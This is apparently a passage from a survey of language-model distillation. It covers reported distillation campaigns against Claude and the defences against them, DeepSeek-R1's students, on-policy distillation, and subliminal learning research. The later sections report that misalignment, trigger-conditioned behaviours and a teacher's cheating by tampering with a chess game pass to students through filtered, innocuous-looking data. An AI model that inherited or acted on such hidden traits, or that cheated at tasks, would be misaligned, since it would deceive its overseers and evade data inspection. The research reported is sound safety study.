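The reported scale grew over the year. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). In September, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which includes a chapter on distillation. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives Anthropic's figure for Alibaba as over 151 million exchanges between May and July.

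### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic has an interest in these accusations because the accused companies are its competitors, and in its February report it uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. It attributes the accounts to the three companies based on technical records and says industry partners saw some of the same activity, but outsiders can't check most of this. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed, a technology news site, covered the accusations.

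According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar charge in February, when it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect outputs. In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), published a joint advisory on large-scale distillation by Chinese developers. It names six companies and puts the total at billions of tokens, while the Berkeley experiments used at most 150 million. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

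Parts of the advisory are hard to accept as written. It states that DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release that January. Later updates to the DeepSeek models might explain some of this, but they can't explain the claim about the original R1. The models listed for Moonshot include GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download.

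A bigger gap in the evidence is how the Claude data affected the student models. The number of exchanges shows how much data a company collected, but it is weak evidence of how much its model improved. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are only about three times the size of Alpaca's dataset. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the Claude data, which only the accused companies can do.

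Nathan Lambert, whose Olmo models learned from both open and closed teachers, objects to calling distillation an "attack". In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he argues that distillation is standard practice and that the abuse is using false identities and extracting reasoning that a developer meant to hide. He notes that Nvidia's Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese ones, and that Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled from OpenAI.

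Lambert also shows how hard it is to say where a model's training data came from. A developer might use GPT to write training data for a small model that converts PDFs into text, use that model to produce a large body of clean text, and train a new model on the text. It is unclear whether the new model counts as distilled from GPT.

He reports an argument that distillation may even help the leading companies, because a developer that relies on it may never learn the techniques it would need to take the lead. This fits the Berkeley team's view that a teacher's abilities roughly cap those of its imitators.

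### Other people's conversations

Some of the material in these campaigns seems to have come from people who did not know they were involved. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises press coverage of the September report, describes companies that silently passed their customers' requests to Claude, fed it conversations between users and the companies' own models, or bought transcripts from resellers. According to the article, Xiaomi replayed users' conversations and coding sessions. This is a second-hand account of one company's accusations, so the details deserve some caution.

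Like ShareGPT's chats, such transcripts are attractive for training because they contain real requests, with the vagueness and complaints that simulated users tend to leave out. But ShareGPT's users had at least chosen to make their chats public. A coding session can contain a company's source code or passwords, and a student model that memorises them could repeat them to strangers. Users who don't know that a copy exists can't ask for its deletion.

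### Whether safeguards carry over

Anthropic's main safety argument is that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also warns that capabilities can spread without the matching safety measures.

The Berkeley experiments seemed to show the opposite. The student models produced less toxic outputs as they trained on more ChatGPT conversations, because they learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT does.

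Both can be true, since a student can only copy refusals that are in its data. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations include many, but millions of exchanges about programming and tool use probably include very few, and a developer can delete those. Other protections, such as separate classifiers that block dangerous requests, are not part of the model's answers, so imitation would not transfer them.

The student's developer can still add its own safety training, but Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) complains that companies have released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities. Its example is Zhipu, which it says distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they restrict models.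 For cyber capabilities, that depends on what the student could have learned without the teacher, which the exchange counts don't measure.

### What a defended teacher's answers are worth

Developers can also make their models' outputs less useful as training data. The most valuable part is usually the reasoning a model writes before its answer, so companies now tend to show users only a summary of it. 许 reports a test of this by Anthropic in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article written for a Chinese financial news site about the October measures. A student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, compared with 71.8% when trained on summaries.

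So training on the exact reasoning scored almost nine points higher than training on the summaries, but the student trained on summaries was still good at programming. Without the student's score before training, it is unclear how much of that ability came from Claude. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a similar advantage for exact reasoning in coding and defensive security.

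Anthropic says its new defences have cut the number of reasoning tokens that distillers harvest by 90% to 99%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic calls the evidence early, and it can count only the extraction it notices. The defences also cost it money, because it turned away paying traffic that 许 puts at trillions of tokens.

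A different approach is to give suspected distillers worse data. The three US agencies recommend subtly altering the responses these users receive. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, study ways to rewrite a teacher's reasoning so that it teaches a student less or leaves a watermark. *The Distillation Game* suggests that standard tests overstate the strength of such defences, because students recover much more ability when they concentrate on the most useful examples.

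Altered answers are also a problem for everyone else who uses a teacher's outputs. A researcher whom the provider wrongly suspects would get slightly degraded data with no warning, and the usual filters for form and novelty would not catch it. Hidden reasoning hurts ordinary customers too. O'Shei objects that they pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to notice when an agent has stopped following its instructions.

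## DeepSeek-R1: teaching smaller models with written reasoning

Models trained in 2023 to imitate ChatGPT learned from its finished answers, and picked up its style but little of its ability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, along with six smaller models trained on such reasoning. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o on competition mathematics.

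An example from the training data shows what the reasoning adds. The problem asks for the only positive integer $n$ that makes a certain minimum sum a whole number, and the answer is 12. A student that sees just the 12 can only memorise it or learn to guess. The written reasoning treats the sum as the length of a path and finds that its minimum is $\sqrt{n^4+289}$. It then sets this equal to a whole number $m$ and rearranges:

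$$(m-n^2)(m+n^2)=289$$

Since 289 is 17², the factors must be 1 and 289, or 17 and 17. The second pair would make $n$ zero, and the first gives $n=12$. The reasoning includes a recheck of the steps after a result that looks too simple.

Factoring a difference of squares or rechecking a suspicious result is useful in many problems, while knowing that this answer is 12 helps only with this one. Written reasoning also breaks the calculation into small steps, each of which follows fairly easily from the ones before it. A model that has to answer at once must instead do the whole calculation before its first token.

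### How DeepSeek built the dataset

R1 learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. After the first stage of this training, DeepSeek had the model attempt each problem several times and kept only the correct attempts.

DeepSeek checked many of the answers with fixed rules, for example by comparing a result with the known answer. For others, it showed the attempt and a reference answer to DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model, and asked whether the attempt was correct. It also threw out reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, because it was hard to read.

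This produced about 600,000 examples. Roughly 200,000 more, taken partly from V3's training data, cover tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions.

| Domain | Examples | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |

The dataset contains about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times as many as the largest dataset in the Berkeley imitation experiments. DeepSeek estimates that the GPU time to create it cost about $10,000, compared with $202,000 for the reinforcement learning run that trained R1-Zero, R1's predecessor.

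A correct final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022), an early experiment in this kind of distillation, people read a teacher model's reasoning on questions about dates and found errors in 28% of the examples with correct answers. Student models still did 5–11% better when trained on all the examples with correct answers than on only those with sound reasoning, because the better quality didn't make up for having fewer examples.

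### Six students, and reinforcement learning as the alternative

DeepSeek trained four students from Alibaba's Qwen models and two from Meta's Llama models, using only supervised fine-tuning. These are some of the scores that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports, in percent:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Student, 1.5B (Qwen) | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
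| Student, 7B (Qwen) | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 32B (Qwen) | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 70B (Llama) | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

AIME is a mathematics competition for strong American school students, GPQA Diamond has difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems.

A developer could also skip the teacher and run reinforcement learning on the small model directly. DeepSeek tried this on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, for more than 10,000 training steps. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, far below the distilled student's 72.6% and 57.2%.

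Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes does right, and small models seldom produce long, successful reasoning on their own. In DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, the answers grew longer but became repetitive, and scores on the AIME math exam barely changed. Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary chat version. DeepSeek chose this model because it came out before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, so its training data could not have included o1's reasoning.

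The comparison leaves out the work of making the teacher, a model with 671 billion parameters that first had to be trained with reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that going beyond the best existing models may still require this kind of training. A developer can also combine the two methods. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to improve the distilled students substantially, but left that work to others.

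### How much of the earlier pessimism survives

For mathematics and programming, the results from R1's students overturn the 2023 finding that imitation barely improves scores on tests with fixed answers. The evidence is weaker for gains in knowledge. The 1.5B student got three times GPT-4o's score on AIME but trailed it by 16 points on GPQA, which requires a lot of science knowledge. The 32B student, trained on the same text, scored 28 points higher on GPQA than the 1.5B student, which fits the Berkeley team's view that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. DeepSeek's comparison of the students includes no test of plain factual recall, so it gives little evidence of whether they learned to make up facts.

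Besides learning from worked reasoning, these students had much better base models than the students of 2023 and trained on far more data, with checked answers. The two smallest Qwen students started from versions specialised in mathematics. The reasoning probably accounts for a good share of the gain, since Anthropic's comparison of full reasoning with summaries found a difference of almost nine points in programming. But the results also fit the Berkeley team's advice to build better base models.

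### The strongest model may not teach best

Most open projects used R1 as their teacher because it was the strongest reasoning model with public weights. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, tested this habit along with other choices in more than 1,000 experiments. For each one they built a dataset of 31,600 examples and trained the same student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they varied the teacher for the mathematics questions, the student's average scores were:

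| Teacher | Mathematics | Code | Science | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 71.6 | 10.9 | 53.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8 | 14.9 | 46.7 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 49.0 | 7.1 | 38.2 | 30.6 |

QwQ-32B was the best teacher overall, although R1 scores higher on two science tests, by 8 points on GPQA and 23 on JEEBench. QwQ may teach better because it comes from the same model family as the student, so its text may be closer to what the student would write. If so, a Llama student might do better with a different teacher.

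Filtering the answers did not help either. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions and, for each filter, drew 31,600 of the answers that passed. Training on a random half of the answers gave an average score of 41.6, compared with 40.0 for answers that a GPT model had verified and 38.0 for answers without long paragraphs. Training on the full unfiltered set gave 41.9.

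This doesn't contradict Sheen and Zhou's result that a model learns nothing from its own unchecked answers, because unchecked answers from QwQ and R1 contain information that the student lacks. A wrong solution may also contain many correct steps, and a filter for correctness tends to remove the hardest questions because the teacher gets those wrong most often. The filter also can't detect unwanted traits that pass to the student through unrelated text.

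The choice of questions made more difference. Using two good sources of programming questions gave an average score of 41.3, while mixing 16 sources gave 36.4. Asking the teacher the same question up to 16 times worked about as well as collecting more questions, so a dataset is easy to enlarge. The final version, OpenThoughts3, has 1.2 million examples, built from only about 75,000 questions with 16 answers each. A 7B student trained on it averaged 55.3 across 12 tests, compared with 42.9 for DeepSeek's own 7B student.

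### Students too small for their teacher

A very small model may be unable to follow a strong teacher's reasoning. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained students of different sizes on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems, using either long solutions that included reflection and checking or short ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 27.0 after training on the long solutions and 34.2 after the short ones, while the 32B model did better with the long solutions, averaging 73.0 compared with 59.3 for the short ones. The smallest student, at 0.5B parameters, also learned more from a 3B teacher than from a 72B one. A 3B student did better with a mixture of one long solution for every four short ones than with either kind alone.

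In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) added the missing comparison with the students' scores before distillation, and found that the training had lowered them in most cases. These students had already had extensive post-training, so Li and colleagues had largely measured which teacher lowered scores less. They had also kept only the problems that both teachers solved, which removed one of the stronger teacher's main advantages.

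Kajitsuka and colleagues then moved to tasks on which students trailed their teachers by more than 30 points on average, and used every correct answer from each teacher. Distillation now usually helped. When the two teachers differed greatly in ability, the stronger one produced students that were better or about as good. The smallest students still showed signs of learning more from the weaker teacher in 8 of the 11 tasks that compared a 14B teacher with a 72B one, but in only 2 of the 10 that compared short reasoning with long. Most of these results come from single runs on small test sets.

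DeepSeek's 1.5B student shows that a small model can learn from long reasoning, but it was trained on about 800,000 examples and started from a base model specialised in mathematics. Li and colleagues likewise found that students specialised in mathematics had less difficulty with long reasoning, which suggests that missing knowledge is part of the problem. In *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) fit the training material to such gaps. Their method finds the topics on which a student trails its teacher, puts them in order, and moves on only once the student reaches 90% of the teacher's score.

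### Letting the student write

Even a well-chosen teacher's text is off-policy, so it gives the student little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Mistakes are almost certain in reasoning this long. A student that gets one token in a thousand wrong makes about six mistakes in a 6,000-token solution.

On-policy distillation avoids this problem. The student writes the solution, and the teacher reads it and computes how likely it would have been to write each token. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, gives the loss, which in the notation used for SFT is:

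$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, which writes the answer $y$, and $\pi_T$ is the teacher. The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Suppose the student has written "17 × 6 =" and gives 102 a probability of 60% and 112 a probability of 40%, treating each number as one token. The teacher gives them 95% and 5%. The divergence is $0.6\log(0.60/0.95)+0.4\log(0.40/0.05)\approx 0.56$, and it would be zero if the two models gave the same probabilities.

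In practice, developers often score only the token the student wrote, using $\log\pi_T-\log\pi_\theta$. If the student wrote 112, the score is $\log(0.05/0.40)\approx-2.08$, and training makes that token less likely. If it wrote 102, the score is $+0.46$. The teacher also scores the tokens that follow. After a wrong 112, a teacher that is good at checking its work gives a high probability to a word like "wait", so the student gets practice recovering from its own error.

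This is the reverse KL divergence, with the student's distribution first. SFT on a teacher's text minimises the forward version, with the teacher's first, which penalises a limited student differently. Suppose the teacher uses each of two methods half the time, and the student uses one of them 99% of the time. The forward divergence is 1.61 and the reverse is 0.64. If the student never uses the other method, the forward divergence becomes infinite, while the reverse rises only to 0.69. Reverse KL therefore allows a small model to concentrate on one good method, though its outputs are then less varied.

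In Lambert's analogy with imitation learning, when the teacher corrects the learner's own attempts, the worst-case error grows only in proportion to the solution's length. Doubling the length would then double that error instead of quadrupling it.

The method requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, and the two models normally need to share a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). It works best, then, within one developer's family of models. Companies that had only the text of Claude's answers could not use it in this form.

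On-policy distillation can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) compares it with SFT on a teacher's checked answers, using 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 students. In one of two settings, the SFT student's score rose from 37.8 to 47.5 during reinforcement learning. The student prepared with on-policy distillation finished with a higher score in both settings.

In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), however, on-policy distillation made fast progress but soon stalled, and simply combining it with reinforcement learning brought no clear further gain. Using the teacher's probabilities to adjust the reward signal worked better. On LiveCodeBench, a 4B student trained this way scored 56.0, about three points more than with either method alone.

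### Several specialist teachers

Developers in 2026 use on-policy distillation mostly to combine the skills of specialist teachers. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains why they train the specialists separately. Reinforcement learning in one domain tends to weaken what a model learned in the previous one, so a single model that goes through mathematics, then code, then tool use may lose some of its mathematics. In the combined loss, each teacher has a weight $w_k(x)$ that depends on the prompt, and the weights add up to 1:

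$$\sum_k w_k(x)\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{T_k}\big)$$

On a programming problem, for example, the coding teacher can have a weight of 1 and the others 0.

According to Hugging Face, these teachers are usually no larger than the student. They are checkpoints of the same base model, trained further in one domain with reinforcement learning. GLM-5 has no such specialists, but after its reinforcement learning stages, a final round of distillation from an earlier checkpoint restores abilities the model lost during those stages. In Cursor's coding model Composer 2.5, the teacher is the same model as the student but with a hint in its prompt, and the student learns to do without the hint.

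Training with a teacher is faster because the teacher scores every token, while reinforcement learning typically gives one score for a whole attempt. According to the Qwen3 Technical Report, training with a teacher gave better results than reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the GPU hours.

### What the teacher has to add

The specialists' value seems to come from their reinforcement learning. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this by distilling from different versions of a teacher. The unmodified teacher raised a student's accuracy from 18.9% to 33.6%. After further reinforcement learning, the same teacher raised it to between 38.5% and 43.7%, depending on the checkpoint, all above the unmodified teacher's own accuracy. Further SFT of the teacher helped the student only slightly. Students closed about 60% of the accuracy gap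 with their teacher, so they stopped improving when the teacher did. The teacher was also more accurate after reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show whether an equally accurate teacher without it would have helped as much.

*Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's report on a family of small models, found much the same with preference training. A preference-tuned teacher always gave substantially better results than its earlier SFT checkpoint. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, offer weaker support from the open model Olmo 3. Training on answers from the checkpoint after reinforcement learning moved a model's weights in a direction closer to that of the teacher's own post-training, with a similarity of 0.132 instead of 0.112. They did not compare the students' test scores.

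A teacher that has learned only from the student's own data adds little once that data is plentiful. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on Tülu 3, a dataset of 939,000 requests with answers, and distilled it into smaller Llama models using the same data. They compared these students with ones trained only by SFT on the answers. With 10,000 examples, the distilled students scored up to 5 points higher. The advantage shrank as the data grew and was mostly gone beyond 80,000 examples. On the full dataset, the 8B student averaged 51.5 with distillation and 51.6 without.

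Liu and colleagues conclude that a student with enough data can learn most of what the teacher knows directly from the answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the teacher still averaged 66.4, almost 15 points more than the student. Some of that gap probably reflects the teacher's size and pretraining, which neither method passes on. When the researchers replaced the teacher with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had trained on much more data and with human feedback, the 8B student gained about 4 points even on the full dataset.

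## Subliminal learning: traits that pass through unrelated data

Most of the faults described so far were visible in the data. For example, anyone who searched UltraChat could find the needless disclaimers that its students picked up. But a student can also inherit a trait from text in which nobody can find it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with lists of numbers and named the effect.

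Researchers used a system prompt to give a model a preference for owls, then had it continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest, without the owl prompt. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and over 60% afterwards. As a control, they used numbers that the same model generated without the owl prompt. The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees.

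Harmful traits can pass to a student in the same way. The team fine-tuned one teacher to write insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned. A student trained on its number lists became misaligned too, even after the team had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In a more realistic version, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems. The team kept only correct solutions whose reasoning looked harmless, a stricter filter than most distillation projects use. The student still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of aligned teachers did not. Traits also passed through computer code.

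Cloud and colleagues could not reliably detect the traits in the data, either by reading many examples or by asking language models to classify them. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano passed traits to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but not to Qwen2.5. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, which gives the condition for transfer as the teacher and student having the same or "behaviourally matched" base models.

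### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are, and will normally move it closer.

The squared-error case shows why. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights, and let the teacher's weights be $\theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta_T$, where $\varepsilon$ is small and $\Delta_T$ is the change that gave the teacher its trait. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, for an input $x$. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon J(x)\Delta_T$. A gradient step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights in the direction

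$$\Delta_S = \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big]\,\Delta_T$$

To see whether the student moves the same way as the teacher did, take the product of the two changes:

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\|J(x)\,\Delta_T\|^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

An average of squares can't be negative, and this one is zero only if the teacher's change didn't affect its outputs on the training inputs.

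A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, illustrates this. Its tendency to name owls is $a$, and its tendency to write a certain number is $a+b$. Both weights start at zero. Training the teacher to name owls raises $a$ to 1, which also raises its number tendency to 1. A student is then trained to match only the number tendency. Because that tendency depends equally on both weights, gradient descent raises each to 0.5, giving the student half the teacher's tendency to name owls. If a different model's tendency to name owls were $-a$, training it on the same numbers would make it less likely to name owls.

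The theorem covers only one small training step and doesn't guarantee the size of the effect. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, whereas the owl teacher had only a different prompt. Still, the effect also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits. A student learned to recognise digits by training on its teacher's outputs for images that weren't digits, using only the outputs that don't stand for digits.

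### The dispute over adapters

In 2026 researchers disagreed about whether the effect depends on a particular way of fine-tuning. To save memory, many developers freeze a model's weights and train a small adapter instead. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix $W_0$:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ sets the adapter's size, and $\alpha$ scales its effect. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning updates 16 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter updates 64,000.

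Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 number lists per animal, using LoRA adapters of many ranks. Transfer was weak at very low ranks, grew stronger as rank increased, and then faded. It peaked at rank 8 for cats and at rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. It never occurred for dolphins, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning.

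They also found that the system prompt in the test usually had to match the one in training. These are the percentages of answers that named the wolf after training at rank 32, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model:

| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
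| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

The roughly 19% in the last column probably comes from the ChatGPT prompt itself, since it barely depends on the training prompt. For cats and eagles, Nief and colleagues found that applying the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the effect, while applying it everywhere except that word removed the effect. In these students, then, the preference depended on a word that occurred in every training example. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA settings.

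In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with much smaller models. They found that a teacher's preference for an animal transferred to students under full fine-tuning too. They used Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters and no post-training. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on the teachers' number lists, and compared each student with a control trained on numbers from the original model.

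The Pythia family also let them vary what teacher and student have in common. Its published variants were supposed to include some with different starting weights, but the team discovered that these all had the same ones, and had to retrain two models. The table shows how many students named the animal with a higher probability than every control did, and the median gain among those students:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
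|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared start isn't necessary, but the effect is usually tiny without it. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that a shared start is enough. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models tended to come after long training that damaged the student's language. OLMo-1B students had almost no such damage, and their median gain was 9.6 points when teacher and student were the same model and 2.5 points when they differed in both starting weights and pretraining text.

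### What the conflicting results have in common

The learning rate and the amount of data explain most of the disagreement about full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one in their setup. When Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the rate separately for each rank in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, the rise and fall with rank disappeared, and the lowest ranks showed the strongest effect.

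After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating lists was less effective than adding new ones, as students with large adapters showed less of the preference after 40 passes over the same 10,000 lists than after two passes over 25,800 different ones.

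Feng and colleagues think memorisation explains this. A student with many adjustable weights can fit a small dataset by memorising each list. Memorising gets harder as lists are added, until it is easier to learn the leaning they all share. A small adapter has little room to memorise, so it learns the leaning sooner. In line with this, penalties on large weight changes also strengthened the effect in students with large adapters. This is awkward for developers, who often use small adapters and such penalties to keep fine-tuning from changing unrelated behaviour.

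*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found something similar in Qwen3-VL, which handles images as well as text. After students were trained on 100,000 number lists, the probability of trait answers rose nearly as much at rank 256 as at rank 8, and fully fine-tuned students still produced cats more often than the original model.

The finding about matching prompts still stands, because Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same default prompt as in training. Results still conflict on whether transfer needs a chat template (the markers that separate the speakers). Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Qwen when they left out the template, but preferences transferred in Pythia, although base models like it don't normally use one. The models, teachers and length of training all differed, so the cause is unclear.

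### What the student learns

A prompt such as "You love cats" shifts a model's activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, averaged this shift over many number prompts $x$, much as Jeong and colleagues found their vector for the user role:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big]$$

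Fine-tuning shifted the student's activations in a direction similar to $v_{\text{teacher}}$. Removing $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher's activations while it wrote its numbers kept students from picking up almost any of the preference. Cancelling the learned shift in a trained student removed more than half of the preference.

This explains how training on numbers can pass on a preference for cats. Adding the vector makes the model more likely to mention cats, but it also slightly changes the probabilities of many unrelated tokens, including digits. The filter removes mentions of cats but leaves the changes in the digits. A student with the same weights can reproduce those changes well by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. In a different model, the same concept affects digit probabilities differently, so training on the numbers doesn't teach that model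 the preference.

The account also predicts which traits will not transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the teacher's vector directly to Qwen did not make it name the animal, and students trained on the number lists did not learn the preference either.

But a single vector does not fully explain subliminal learning. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce the full effect with one, and *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes students that learned more than a vector could supply. Dubiński's team trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, which turns four whole numbers into four others. No pretraining text could have taught this mapping. The teacher then wrote word lists and answers to ordinary requests, and the team filtered out digits and words connected with the task.

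A student trained on this material accounted for 38% of the variation in the correct outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. The student needed the teacher's probabilities to do this. A student trained only on the text learned to answer with four whole numbers, but did not learn which numbers were correct.

Text alone was enough to pass on a skill the student already had in part. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B counted the letters in a string of words correctly 27.3% of the time. After training on ordinary answers from a teacher that was good at counting, it reached 59.8%. Training on answers from the original model brought no improvement. A steering vector trained directly on the counting task reached only 48.8%. It failed completely on counts higher than those in its training data, while the student got 11.1% of them right. The teacher's answers did not improve counting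 in Nemotron, a student from another model family.

Dubiński and colleagues also passed on behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its numbers answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for the others. Another teacher cheated by tampering with a chess game it could not otherwise win. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

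### Does clean data dilute the effect?

Mixing in data from other sources may not reliably prevent subliminal learning. In a 2025 experiment by Schrodi and colleagues, the effect nearly disappeared when 25% of the data came from a teacher without the trait. However, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) reports that clean data can make the effect stronger.

In one experiment, a teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added to the training data 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the instruction. With this addition, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Longer training on the original 5,000 lists did not have this effect.

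The name explains why the two results differ. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples, the German disappeared in every setting they tried. In the 2025 experiment, presumably nothing in the prompts marked the biased teacher's lists, so clean data could only weaken the signal. When there is a name, the student can link the trait to it, and the clean lists show that the task itself has nothing to do with German.

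Clarke and colleagues capture this in a simple regression model. The fraction of the trait that reaches the student is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

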